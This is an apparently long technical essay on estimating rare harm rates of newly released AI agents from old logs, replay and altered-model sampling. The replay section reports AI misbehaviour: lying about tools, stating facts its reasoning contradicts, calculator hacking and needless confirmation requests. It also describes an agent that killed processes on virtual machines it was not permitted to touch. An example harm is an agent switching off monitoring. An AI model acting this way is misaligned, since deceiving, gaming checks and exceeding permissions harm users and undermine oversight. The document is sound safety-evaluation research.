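When a company releases one agent after another, old logs become less useful with each release, and they do so faster if the updates all change the agent in the same direction. Suppose each update alone would give an effective sample size of 0.64, as in the benign Wordle drift, and that the logarithms of the weights follow a bell curve. Their variance is then −ln 0.64, or about 0.45, for each update. These variances add if the updates change the agent in unrelated ways, but the total variance grows with the square of the number of updates if they all change it in the same direction.

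| Releases since the logs | Unrelated changes | Changes in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 64% |
| 2 | 41% | 17% |
| 5 | 11% | 0.001% |

Developers often change an agent in the same direction over several releases, for example towards longer plans or fewer questions to the user. Logs from five versions ago could then be almost worthless, even if every update was small. The company should normally start with logs from the latest release, and use older logs only if the weights show that they are still useful.

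Small, frequent releases would help with estimates. With an effective sample size of 64%, the company would need about 47,000 logs to match 30,000 fresh runs, and an agent that handles a million tasks a year produces that many in about 17 days. This figure assumes that the effective sample size is a fair guide to the harm in question, which is not true of harms that have become more common. A certificate is also much harder to obtain than an estimate. Without a proven maximum weight, the safe-mass method would need about 416 million logs for the same small update.

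Improving an agent can also make its old logs less useful. In the Wordle test, the logs kept 3% of their value for the improver, which was the model worth releasing. They kept most of their value for the drift model, but that model played no better than the one it replaced.

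## Do coarser actions, outcome models or planned exploration help?

Two agents can make the same decisions but almost never use the same words. One might write "I'll clear the cache first" and the other "Clearing the cache now", and both run the same command. Importance weights treat these as different runs. As a result, much of the variance in the weights can come from differences in wording that are unrelated to harm.

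### Weighting decisions instead of words

The company could sort actions into classes, such as which tool the agent calls, and weight each log by the candidate's total probability of the actions in the class divided by the predecessor's. This is called a marginalised weight. Saito and Joachims (2022) developed the method for single decisions in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*. In their experiments, the variance of the ordinary estimator, which weights by individual action, grew more than 300-fold when the number of possible actions rose from 10 to 5,000. They prove that weighting by class never gives a higher variance than weighting by action.

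The gain could be large for an agent. Suppose a run of 10,000 tokens contains 50 tool calls, and the squared ratio for the choice of tool averages 1.05 at each call. The squared weight of the run then averages about 11.5, so a million logs are about as informative as 87,000 fresh runs. In the earlier two-word example, a million logs were as informative as 46 fresh runs.

Classes can also fill some gaps in overlap. In the disk example, the predecessor deleted files in 2% of tasks, while the candidate deletes files in 0.5% and wipes the whole disk in another 1%. If wipes and deletions share a class, its weight is 1.5/2 = 0.75, and the estimated harm rate is 0.75%. This is closer to the true rate of 1.25% than the 0.25% from ordinary weights, but it is still too low because every wipe does harm and only half of the deletions do.

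The method assumes that once the class is known, the exact action makes no difference to harm, which can be badly wrong. For example, the shell command "rm -rf build" deletes a folder of temporary files, while "rm -rf data" deletes the user's work. Suppose both agents run one of these commands in 20,000 of every million tasks, but the predecessor picks the data folder 50 times and the candidate picks it 500 times. The class has a weight of 1, so the estimate is 50 per million, half the company's limit. The true rate is 500 per million, five times the limit.

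Saito and Joachims give a formula for this error. For a class with two actions, it is

Error = *p* × *s*₁*s*₂ × (*h*₁ − *h*₂) × (*w*₂ − *w*₁)

Here *p* is the class's share of the logs, *s* is each action's share of the class, *h* is the action's chance of causing harm, and *w* is its ordinary weight. For the two commands this comes to 0.02 × 0.9975 × 0.0025 × (−1) × 9.02, or −450 per million. Putting the data folder in a separate class would remove the error, but someone would have to think of doing so beforehand. Finer classes also bring back some of the variance. The ideal classes would be "harmful" and "harmless", but using them would require the candidate's probability of the harmful class, which is the number the company wants to find.

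The assumption is harder to satisfy over a long run, because the exact command also affects the tool's reply and everything the agent does next. Class probabilities are also hard to calculate. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* describes software that matched an agent's text to a list of permitted commands. When the agent wrote "go to garbagecan 1.", the software found no match and ran "go to cabinet 1". The probability of that command is the sum of the probabilities of every text the software would have turned into it, and nobody can list all those texts. The company would have to estimate the probabilities by sampling both models many times at each logged step.

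By the error formula, using classes adds no error if the two actions have the same ordinary weight, however much their harm differs. This happens when the update changes only which class the agent picks, not the model that writes the details.

*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* is a small real example. Seven students used a health coach and rated 280 of its turns. The team compared rules for choosing a tool (search, code, email or none) and a style (concise or detailed), and kept the underlying language model fixed. With only eight combinations, the weights stayed moderate, and the cap of 50 affected at most 0.29% of turns. But the team had to estimate the old system's probabilities, and its estimates for tools were off by about 16 percentage points on average. It also treated each turn as a separate decision and made no claim about whole conversations.

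A rule that always used a tool had the highest estimated total score, 0.304, compared with 0.044 for never using one. But for users with low health literacy and high self-confidence, it did worse on both objective results and satisfaction than using no tools. If the company also replaced the language model, the weights for tool and style would not account for any change in the advice itself.

### Weighting situations instead of histories

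Grouping actions into classes makes each ratio less variable, but the ratios are still multiplied across steps. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* avoids multiplying across steps by weighting situations. Each step's weight is the ratio of how often the two agents visit that situation, times the ratio of how likely they are to take the logged action there.

The paper's example is a ring of positions. Suppose the old agent steps clockwise 70% of the time and the new one steps anticlockwise 70% of the time. Both visit every position equally often, so the weight is just the ratio of their probabilities for a single step. The square of this weight averages 1.76 however long the run, whereas the square of the product of the ratios for every step averages about 4 × 10²⁴ after 100 steps.

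This works because the agents keep returning to the same positions. A coding agent's situation includes everything it has read and done, so two runs rarely share one after the first few steps, and the ratio of visits reduces to the earlier product. To make situations recur, the company would need a short summary of each one, such as the open files, the permissions and the last command. Leaving out anything relevant to harm could bias the estimate. The company would also have to estimate the ratio of visits, since neither model can compute it. The paper's method searches for weights under which the weighted arrivals at each situation match that situation's weight. It checks the match with a chosen set of test functions, so errors that those functions can't detect remain.

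### Predicting the outcome

An outcome model predicts how likely an action is to cause harm. The company could average its predictions over the candidate's choices and not use weights at all, but it would have no way of knowing how wrong the model was. The doubly robust estimator uses the weights to correct the model. For a single decision, each log contributes

Σₐ *C*(*a*) *q*(*a*) + *w* × (*h* − *q*(logged action))

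where *q* is the predicted chance of harm. The first part is the model's forecast for the candidate, and the second is the model's error on the logged action, multiplied by the importance weight.

In the original disk example, suppose the model predicts that 40% of deletions do harm, when the true figure is 50%. The forecast harm rate is 0.005 × 0.4 = 0.2%. The 200 logged deletions have an average error of 0.1 and a weight of 0.25 each, so correcting for this error adds 0.05 percentage points. The total is 0.25%, which is the correct rate.

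The name refers to the fact that the estimate is right on average if either the weights or the model is correct. Correct weights remove the model's errors on average, and a correct model has no systematic errors for bad weights to magnify. The estimator gives no protection when both are wrong, and it can't correct predictions about actions that are missing from the logs, such as wiping the disk. When the candidate sometimes wipes the disk, the estimate is 1.25% if the model predicts that wipes always do harm and 0.25% if it predicts that they never do, and the predecessor's logs can't show which prediction is right.

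A perfect model would halve the variance in the disk example, which is as good as having twice as many logs. Learning such a model is difficult when harm is rare. A model that always predicts "harmless" would be right on more than 99.9% of the company's logs, but it would make the doubly robust estimate identical to the ordinary one.

Even a perfect outcome model can't make estimates precise when runs are long. Jiang and Li prove a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimator when the agent's situation is its whole history and nothing else is known about the environment. The limit is the sum, over the steps, of the squared weight so far times the remaining uncertainty about what the environment will do. Suppose a server's reply at the end of a 10,000-token run decides whether the run does harm, and the chance of a harmful reply is 1 in 10,000. In the two-word example, the squared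 weight averages 22,000 by the end of the run, so the variance is about 2.2 per log. With a million logs, the standard error is about 0.15 percentage points, which is 15 times the rate the company wants to certify.

### Simulating the environment

*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models* learns a simulator of the environment from the old logs. The simulator generates a compressed version of the agent's next observation by starting from random noise and gradually removing the noise. The candidate reads this and chooses an action, and the two take turns until the simulated run ends. Another part of the simulator then predicts the score. The calculation uses no importance weights.

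The simulator ranked agents much better than the weighted estimates did. Its average rank correlation with real performance was 0.82 over the six comparisons. The next best method, the self-normalised estimate, averaged 0.48, and its successes were spurious. But the simulator's predicted scores were far too high. On household chores, one agent's true success rate fell from 25% to zero as the team replaced more of its choices with random ones, while the simulator's prediction fell only from 79% to 78%.

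Errors of 54 to 78 percentage points are far too large to certify a rate of 0.01%. Even the ranking was unstable, with correlations on that task ranging from −0.50 to 1.00 across single random seeds. The team also found no consistent link between the simulator's errors on held-out logs and the accuracy of its estimates, so a company could not use those errors to tell a good simulator from a bad one. The design keeps simulated runs close to the logged ones, so it is poorly suited to finding new harms.

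### Matching similar responses

Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, replace the ratio of probabilities with a measure of similarity. Their method needs graded responses from the old model and ungraded responses from the new one:

1. Convert every prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings are close together.
2. Choose weights for the old responses that make them resemble the new ones as closely as possible. The measure is how far one would have to move the weighted old points to turn them into the new ones, known as the optimal transport cost.
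3. Have a cheap grader score the new responses.
4. Correct the average score by the cheap grader's errors on the old responses, using the weights from step 2.

The team tested this on Chatbot Arena by estimating how often people preferred the answers of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo to those of other models. The average error was 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with 6.5 to 13 for a doubly robust estimator. The team had to estimate the weights for the doubly robust estimator because the models' probabilities were unavailable, so the comparison doesn't show how accurate it would be with recorded probabilities.

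A company that rents its model could use the method without access to any probabilities. However, the method's main assumption, that the cheap grader makes similar errors on texts with similar embeddings, is risky for harm because the commands that delete "build" and "data" differ by only one word. Similarly, according to the world-model study, two texts that differ only by a "not" may have similar embeddings but lead to very different results.

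More data reduces the error only slowly. If the embedded responses vary in ten independent directions, halving the error at the guaranteed rate of improvement could take about 1,000 times as many graded logs. The smallest error in the Chatbot Arena test was a hundred times the company's limit. The method also doesn't yet handle multi-turn conversations.

### Reporting a range

Where overlap fails, the company can report the range of harm rates that fit the logs, which statisticians call partial identification, instead of guessing a single figure. In the disk wipe example, actions the logs cover account for a harm rate of 0.25%, and the candidate does something the logs don't cover in 1% of tasks. Its harm rate is therefore between 0.25% and 1.25%, before allowing for sampling error. The safe-mass method uses only the top of this range.

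Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, narrow the range by assuming that similar cases have similar outcomes. They derive simple formulas for the two ends of the range. On two partly simulated datasets, the ranges were correct and narrower than without the assumption.

Assuming smoothness is dangerous when estimating harm. Suppose the company assumes that the chances of harm from a wipe and a deletion differ by at most 20 percentage points. Deletions do harm half the time, so the assumed chance for wipes is 30% to 70%. The range for the candidate's harm rate then narrows to 0.55–0.95%, which excludes the true rate of 1.25%. The company can't use the logs to estimate how large a difference to allow, because they contain no wipes.

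### Planning the logs in advance

The company can also change how it collects logs by adding an exploration floor, which gives every action a minimum probability, as the random guesses did in the Wordle test. *Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) points out that this is hard to do with many possible actions without making the service worse for customers.

The problem is far more serious for harmful actions. Suppose an agent picks at random among ten actions in 1% of its decisions, and one of the ten is wiping the disk. About 5% of 50-decision runs would include a wipe. The random picks give each action at least a 0.1% chance at every decision, but a long run could still have an enormous importance weight.

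The most efficient logs would involve even more harm. *Efficient Policy Evaluation with Offline Data Informed Behavior Policy Design*, by Liu, Chen and colleagues, shows that, for a single decision, variance is lowest when the logging agent chooses each action in proportion to the candidate's probability of it times the size of its expected outcome. When the outcome is harm, this agent takes only harmful actions. In the disk example, it would delete files in every task. The standard error would fall to a tenth of its earlier value, but about 5,000 of 10,000 runs would destroy something. This design is reasonable in a sandbox of dummy files, where the company could use old logs to decide which risky situations to test most.

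A safer plan for live work is to let the candidate handle a random share *a* of the runs while the predecessor handles the rest. The logs then come from a mixture of the two agents, and each log's weight is

*C* / (*aC* + (1 − *a*)*P*)

This weight can never exceed 1/*a*. If the candidate handles 5% of the runs, the largest possible weight is 20, even for something the predecessor would never do. The company must choose the agent once per run. If it chose again at every step, the limit of 20 would apply to each step, and the weights over ten steps could multiply to about 10¹³.

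The mixture seems to provide the proven maximum that the 3*M*/*n* rule requires, but the resulting bound is no tighter than the candidate's own runs would give. With no harm in *n* runs, the rule gives a bound of 3/(*an*), and so does a direct test on the *an* runs that the candidate handled. With 600,000 clean runs and a 5% share, both bounds are 1 in 10,000. The predecessor's 570,000 runs add nothing because the bound has to allow for a harm that only the candidate would cause, and those runs can't reveal one.

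The old agent's runs do help estimate harms that both agents cause. If the candidate is *r* times as likely as the predecessor to produce a given kind of harmful run, the formula from the section on variance implies the mixture is worth about *an* + (1 − *a*)*n*/*r* fresh runs. The table applies this to the four invented harms from that section, with *n* = 600,000 runs and a share *a* of 5%.

| Harm | *r* | Fresh runs added by the predecessor's logs | Total, with the candidate's own 30,000 |
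|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting cloud data | 0.1 | 5.7 million | 5.73 million |
| Overwriting a colleague's work | 1 | 570,000 | 600,000 |
| Sending a password to an outside service | 100 | 5,700 | 35,700 |
| Switching off a monitoring system | Infinite | 0 | 30,000 |

The benefit shrinks on long runs, even for familiar harms, because the agents' wording differs. In the two-word example with 10,000 tokens, the predecessor's 570,000 logs would add only as much evidence as about 12,000 fresh runs for a harm that is equally common in both agents.

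The company can also pool its existing logs with new runs by the candidate. A million old logs and 30,000 new runs act like a mixture in which the candidate's share is about 3%. Randomly assigning tasks to the two agents as they arrive is better, since both agents then draw from the same traffic.

### Changing the agent a little at a time

Old logs are more useful when the new agent is closer to the old one, so the company could limit how much each release changes the agent. In experiments, Jiang and Li blended each new policy with the old one, using up to 90% of the old policy. They note that a larger share of the old policy tends to make evaluation easier but gives up some of the improvement.

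A limit on the average change does little to prevent rare harms, because the whole change could be in the harmful runs. Suppose the predecessor's harm rate is 50 per million. The rate can double with a KL divergence of about 0.00002 nats per run. Even a limit of 0.01 nats per run would let the rate grow more than 60-fold, yet some of the fine-tuned models described earlier moved by about 0.004 nats on every token.

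A useful limit has to apply to every possible run. The company could enforce one by running both models side by side and returning control to the old one whenever the next token might push the run's weight above 20. If the agents differ by 0.001 nats per token, a typical run would reach that limit after about 3,000 tokens, or sooner if a few tokens have very large ratios. On longer runs, the old agent would generate most of the remaining tokens.

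Bounds that hold for one release also get looser when the company chains them across several releases. Suppose a million clean logs show that the original agent's harm rate is at most 3 per million, and that no release can make any run more than twice as likely as under the previous release. The bound is 6 per million after one release, 96 after five and 192 after six, which is above the company's limit of 100. The true rate may not have changed, but the bound has to cover the case where every release doubled the probability of the same harmful runs.

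Collecting fresh logs from each release restarts the chain. With a maximum ratio of 2, the company needs 60,000 clean logs from the current agent to certify the next one at 1 in 10,000, which takes about three weeks at a million tasks a year. The current agent must already be well below the limit, because one with a harm rate of 50 per million would cause about three harmful runs in that time, so its record would usually not be clean.

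## What does running the new agent on old conversations add?

Replay avoids part of the weighting problem by having the candidate write the next response in a logged conversation. That response needs no importance weight, but everything before it still comes from the predecessor's run.

### The weight that remains

The earlier run with ratios of 0.9, 1.2 and 0.5 had a weight of 0.54. If the candidate rewrites the third action, the factor of 0.5 drops out, so the context before that action should count as 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 runs. Replay counts it as one.

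In general, let *s* be the context before turn *k*, meaning the task and all the actions and replies in the first *k* − 1 turns. The probabilities of the replies cancel as before, so the context has a weight of

*W*(*s*) = *C*(*a*₁)/*P*(*a*₁) × … × *C*(*a*ₖ₋₁)/*P*(*a*ₖ₋₁)

Let *q*(*s*) be the chance that the candidate's next response to *s* is harmful. Then

True rate at turn *k* = the predecessor's average of *W*(*s*) *q*(*s*)

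Replay estimate = the predecessor's average of *q*(*s*)

If every run reaches turn *k*, the weights average 1 and the true rate equals the replay estimate plus the covariance of *W* and *q*. The first turn needs no weighting, so replay is right on average there if the tasks and tools are realistic. At later turns, the replay estimate is too low if the candidate tends to get itself into situations that it handles badly.

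Suppose the predecessor opens a folder of live data in 1% of runs and the candidate does so in 10%. When the candidate opens the folder, it deletes something important one time in 1,000, and it does no harm elsewhere. The estimate from replay is 0.01 × 0.001, or 10 harmful deletions per million runs. The true rate is 100 per million, because the candidate opens the folder ten times as often as the predecessor.

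The company could multiply each graded response by *W*(*s*), but on long runs this brings back most of the variance. In the two-word example, rewriting the last 1,000 of 10,000 tokens lowers the average squared weight only from 22,000 to about 8,100, so a million replays would give about as much information as 120 fresh runs.

Replay also usually measures harm per response. If a conversation has 20 responses and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm, up to 1 in 500 conversations could include a harmful response.

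### How OpenAI's forecasts did

The largest published test of replay is OpenAI's Deployment Simulation. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, from four models released between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from disallowed sexual content to lying about tools. After each release, they ran the same graders on real traffic and compared the misbehaviour rates with the forecasts from replay.

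The forecasts for three of the models were wholly or partly retrospective. The team made all its forecasts for the fourth, GPT-5.4, before looking at the results. It registered the first ones in March 2026, improved the simulation after the model was in service, and registered new ones in April.

The simulation usually predicted the direction of large changes correctly. Across three successive updates, there were 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction in 12 of them (92%). OpenAI's existing test, which uses conversations that had made earlier models misbehave, was right in seven (54%). Three of its six misses concerned extremism, where none of the models gave unsafe answers on the test, so it predicted no change. When small changes are included, the gap is narrower, with the simulation right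 in 20 of 27 cases and the existing test in 16.

Predicting the rates themselves was harder. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, but for GPT-5.4 the replay forecasts were no better overall than assuming that rates would not change from GPT-5.2. OpenAI scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed counts. Replay scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (*p* = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it was better). It scored better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only three of the nine that changed less.

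| Behaviour, per 100,000 responses | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 | Replay forecast | Rate under GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 17.6 | 22.6 | 45.0 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 56.0 |
| Stating facts its reasoning contradicts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 |

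Replay's estimate for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, which accounts for nearly nine-tenths of its overall deficit. Assuming that the old rate still held would have been off by a factor of only about three. But replay detected a threefold rise in lying about tools, which the old rates could not have shown.

Replay can also find problems that nobody is yet tracking. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues report that an automated audit of simulated conversations would have found it before release. This is only one success, and the behaviour was fairly common. The candidate also seems no more likely to label replayed conversations as tests than real ones. GPT-5.2 did so for 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones.

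### Where the errors came from

To find the cause of the misses, the team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Any difference from GPT-5.4's real rates must then come from the simulated environment (or from chance), since the contexts are the right ones. Comparing that replay with the original one, which used GPT-5.2's conversations, isolates the effect of the old contexts. The two errors multiply:

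Forecast / actual rate = (replay on own contexts / actual rate) × (replay on old contexts / replay on own contexts)

The first factor is the environment error and the second is the context error. They partly cancel when one is above 1 and the other is below it.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main fault was that it generated responses with different software from the live service, and it has since fixed this.

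This is encouraging for replay, because engineers can repair an environment more easily than they can predict how a conversation will go with a new agent. But the models were closely related and the traffic was ordinary chat. Preliminary experiments that simulated several turns brought no meaningful improvement. The study also left out Codex, and context errors could be much larger for coding agents, whose runs diverged quickly in Gonuguntla's experiments.

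### Simulated tools for coding agents

The candidate can't safely make its tool calls on live systems. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model write the tools' replies. They tested this on about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI employees, with GPT-5.5 as the candidate and GPT-5.4 as both the predecessor and the simulator. The simulator had four aids:

- the original run, so that a repeated call could get the same reply
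- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, on which it could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their replies
- read-only access to network services.

Another model compared pairs of runs, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It wrongly chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time without the four aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding traffic, the misbehaviour rates were also roughly within the margin of error of the real ones.

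Such replays can expose serious misbehaviour. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol had permission to delete three remote virtual machines but couldn't find them. It chose three others without asking, killed the processes running on them and removed working copies of code.

Even so, near-perfect realism on average does little to ensure that estimates of rare harms are accurate. Suppose the simulator gives an absurd reply in one run in 1,000, and the candidate responds by doing something destructive. This would lower the 49.5% by at most about 0.05 points, but it would add 1,000 per million to the estimated harm rate, ten times the company's limit. An overly helpful simulator could hide harm just as easily, for example by never producing the confusing error message that triggers it. The original run is also less useful when the candidate takes a very different path, which is when the company most needs a realistic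 environment.

### The public version

Outside researchers can't replay private conversations, so OpenAI also tried WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues had each of three models rewrite the last response in 100,000 of these chats. The average error with the public data was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. Predictions from the public data about which of two models would behave better were right 64% of the time.

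Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models and 19 categories. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Errors in six tool-related categories were about 37 times as large as in the rest. That is a bad sign for the software company, though the data may be as responsible for the gap as the method. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, so they contained little earlier conversation that an old model could have distorted.

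Hiding the model's private reasoning from the grader raised the average error on misaligned behaviour only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. For concealed uncertainty, however, the error roughly tripled. A grader often needs the reasoning to tell whether a model knew it was unsure.

### Why a forecast is not a certificate

Of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, 12 were too low to serve as upper bounds. Multiplying every forecast by four would have covered 19 of the 20 categories, and the last would have needed a factor of 21. The company could use its own past forecast errors in this way to choose a safety factor. But the categories in one release share an environment and a set of graders, so they provide much less evidence than 20 independent trials would.

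The 3/*n* rule does apply to replayed responses. A million clean ones would put the replay rate below 3 per million at 95% confidence. To extend that bound to the candidate's real work, the company needs a maximum for the context weight. If no context is more than *M* times as likely under the candidate, then

True rate per response ≤ 3*M* / *n*

With a million clean replays, *M* could be as high as 33 without the bound exceeding 1 in 10,000. This limit is easier to satisfy than one on whole runs because it excludes the last response. But it is just as hard to prove for a long conversation, and it doesn't protect against unrealistic tools or a grader that misses harms.

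Replay can miss very rare harms even when it is perfectly realistic. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a million replays have about a 10% chance of containing one. The company would need about 30 million replays for a 95% chance. OpenAI therefore describes replay as a complement to adversarial testing and relies on other methods for harms this rare.

### Sampling from a model chosen to misbehave

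Evaluators can make rare harms appear more often in their sample by drawing responses from an altered version of the candidate that misbehaves more often. They then weight each response by the candidate's probability of producing it divided by the altered model's probability of producing it. This is the same formula used for old logs, with the altered model in place of the predecessor.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested this on five small open models and 313 harmful requests. They first showed that checking a single answer to each request can miss harmful behaviour. When one model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave only its most likely response, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled responses to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

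Like the most efficient logging agent described earlier, the ideal sampling model would produce only harmful responses, in the same proportions as the candidate. Nobody can build that model without already knowing the answer, so the team tried many altered versions on a tenth of the requests and chose the one closest to the ideal. Two adjustments kept the weights under control:

- Blending the altered model's probabilities with the candidate's at every token guarantees overlap.
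- Letting the candidate take over after a set number of tokens stops the weight from growing, since every later ratio is 1.

Blending at every token, like switching agents at every step, limits each ratio but not their product. The second adjustment can help more if the decision to misbehave comes early in the response.

The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. For example, it could estimate a rate of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The advantage was greater for rarer behaviour, and the team found the same pattern when it measured how often models flattered users or made things up.

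A 20-fold saving means that *A*, the candidate's average weight over its harmful responses, as used earlier for old logs, is about 0.05. The saving could in theory be much greater. If an altered model misbehaved half the time, in the same way as a candidate with a rate of 1 in 10,000, *A* would be 0.0002 and each sample from the altered model would replace 5,000 from the candidate. Most of that gain disappears if the two models word their harmful responses differently.

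The test is also weakest for the rarest harms. The team checked its estimates against 10,000 direct samples and left out requests for which those samples contained no harm. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the check would rely on about one harmful response. Some estimates were as low as 5 in a trillion, too low to confirm by direct sampling.

### A chosen model and an inherited one

Old logs come from an agent trained to avoid harm, and the company has to accept the *A* that results. An evaluator who chooses the sampling model can target the harm in question, record the model's exact probabilities, and draw more samples if the weights look uneven.

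The chosen model can still miss some kinds of failure. For example, an agent altered to delete files recklessly may never leak a password, and the estimate would then miss any leaks by the candidate. Evaluators could cap the weights by giving the unaltered candidate a fixed share of complete runs, as in the mixture described earlier. An altered agent is also more dangerous than the candidate, so it has to run in a sandbox, which makes the runs less realistic.

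A harder limit is that altering the model makes harmful responses more common without making dangerous tasks more common. A harm rate of 1 in 10,000 could mean that every task carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm, which a good altered model would reveal in a few hundred runs. It could also mean that the candidate nearly always causes harm on one task in 10,000. The altered model would then be no help until the company tried such a task, and the company would need to try about 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of including one.

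Real requests probably fall between these extremes. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each without changing their meaning. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from 0.02% to 45% with the worst of the 25 wordings. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the overall rate.

The team treated each wording's risk as a draw from a distribution. If a share *F* of wordings has a risk below some level, the chance that at least one of *n* new wordings has a risk above that level is 1 − *F*ⁿ. For example, if one wording in 1,000 has a risk above 1%, a thousand new wordings have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. Estimates from 30% of the rewordings predicted the worst cases among the other 70% well, but both groups came from the same 309 requests.

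For agents, the method again multiplies ratios across turns, and evaluators would need a simulated user to supply the replies. The team gives the formula but tested only single responses. A company could combine the method with replay by starting an altered model from old contexts and weighting only its next response. This would find rare bad responses with less computation, but the contexts would still appear as often as they did with the predecessor.

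### Extrapolating instead of weighting

Another method also uses a less safe version of the model but doesn't need weights. It blends the two models' scores for each next token in varying proportions and measures how often each blend misbehaves. In tests on a 4-billion-parameter model, the logarithm of that rate fell roughly linearly as the original model's share rose. Evaluators can fit a line to the blends that misbehave often enough to count and extend it to the original model.

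Suppose the rates are 10%, 1% and 0.1% when the original model makes up 40%, 60% and 80% of the blend. The line then predicts 0.01% for the original model alone.

The test used harmful requests that the original model had not complied with in 100 attempts. The task was to pick out the ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. Extrapolation did this as well as direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer runs, and it did better than importance sampling. This shows that the method can rank requests by risk, which is easier than estimating each rate accurately.

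The straight line is only an observed pattern. If it flattened out beyond 80%, the true rate in the example might be 0.05%, five times the prediction, and the fitted points would not show the error. An importance-sampling estimate with full overlap is right on average, but extrapolation isn't guaranteed to be, so it is better suited to deciding where to test than to supporting a certificate.

### Searching the likely runs

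Lin and colleagues replace random sampling with a search. Their system, BOA, builds a tree of the runs an agent could produce from one prompt. It extends each branch a few tokens at a time, carries out the tool calls and drops branches that become too improbable. The cutoff is a chosen fraction of the probability of a typical run of the same length. The result is a safety score:

Safety score = probability of the safe runs above the cutoff / probability of all runs above the cutoff

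They tried the search on 72 prompts with four models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, spending up to ten minutes on each prompt. It found unsafe runs that the usual test, a single run that always picks the most likely token, had missed. On prompts where all four models passed that test, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model still scored only 0.88.

Developers can read an unsafe run found this way and see how probable it was, which makes it useful evidence. The score is harder to turn into a harm rate because it leaves out everything below the cutoff. In principle, a complete search could bound that rate by counting all unexplored probability as harmful. But if each token in a 1,000-token run has a probability of 0.9, the run has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶, and no search could visit enough such runs to cover a noticeable share of the total. The prompts also came from a safety benchmark, so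 the scores don't reflect any company's traffic.

### When engineers think the replacement is better

Reliability engineers faced a version of this problem before language models existed. When a nuclear plant replaces the software that shuts down its reactor, the old system may have run for years without failing, and everyone expects the new one to be at least as good. Regulators accept similar arguments in other fields. US rules allow some medical devices to be sold if they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and French railway law requires that a change leave the system at least as safe as before.

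Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, ask how strong such an argument is. They describe the belief with one number, *c*, the probability that the new system's failure rate is no higher than the old one's. They consider every set of beliefs consistent with *c* and with what is known about the old system, and report the worst result. This keeps the assessor from relying on unjustified assumptions.

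Before any tests, the results are bleak. If the old system certainly fails once in 1,000 uses, the new system's expected failure rate could be as high as

*c* × 0.001 + (1 − *c*) × 1

With *c* = 0.9, this is about 10%, because the belief leaves a one-in-ten chance that the new system is worse, and in the worst case a worse system fails every time.

Testing the new system without seeing a failure soon rules that out. Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that the old system's failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000, and *c* is still 0.9. The new system's worst-case expected failure rate falls to about 0.5% after 10 tests without failure and 0.104% after 1,000. But it never drops below 0.1%, however many tests the new system passes, because the stated beliefs are consistent with an old system that fails exactly once in 1,000 uses and a new one that is no better.

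An assessor who can describe the old system's possible failure rates in more detail gets a lower floor. In one example, the old rate averages about 1 in 1,000 but could be much lower. With *c* = 0.9, 100,000 clean tests bring the worst-case expected rate down to about 1 in 9,000. An ordinary test needs only about 40,000 clean runs to show the same rate at 99% confidence, so relying on a belief held with this much doubt increases the testing needed. With *c* = 1, the same 100,000 tests support a rate that would otherwise take 175,000, so even complete certainty that the new system is no worse reduces the testing by less than half. The comparison favours the argument, because an expected rate is a weaker claim than a 99% upper limit.

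Littlewood and colleagues show that it is too optimistic to start from the old system's range of possible failure rates and update it with the new system's test results, even when an engineer is certain that the new system is no worse. In one of their examples, the expected failure rate after 10,000 clean tests is about 0.8 in 10,000 by this method and 1.4 in 10,000 in the worst case. A company with a limit of 1 in 10,000 would therefore wrongly pass the system. The method assumes that if the old system is bad, the new one is probably equally bad, which clean tests quickly rule out. But the new system might be only moderately bad, and then it could pass many tests before failing.

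The argument does little for the software company. If its old agent caused harm in 300 of a million runs, a new agent that is no worse could still cause harm at that rate, which is three times the limit. Knowing the old rate precisely doesn't help. At *c* = 0.9, the floor would be about 280 per million. The floor disappears if the old system might be perfect, which is sometimes reasonable to believe of simple safety software, but not of an agent with 300 recorded harms.

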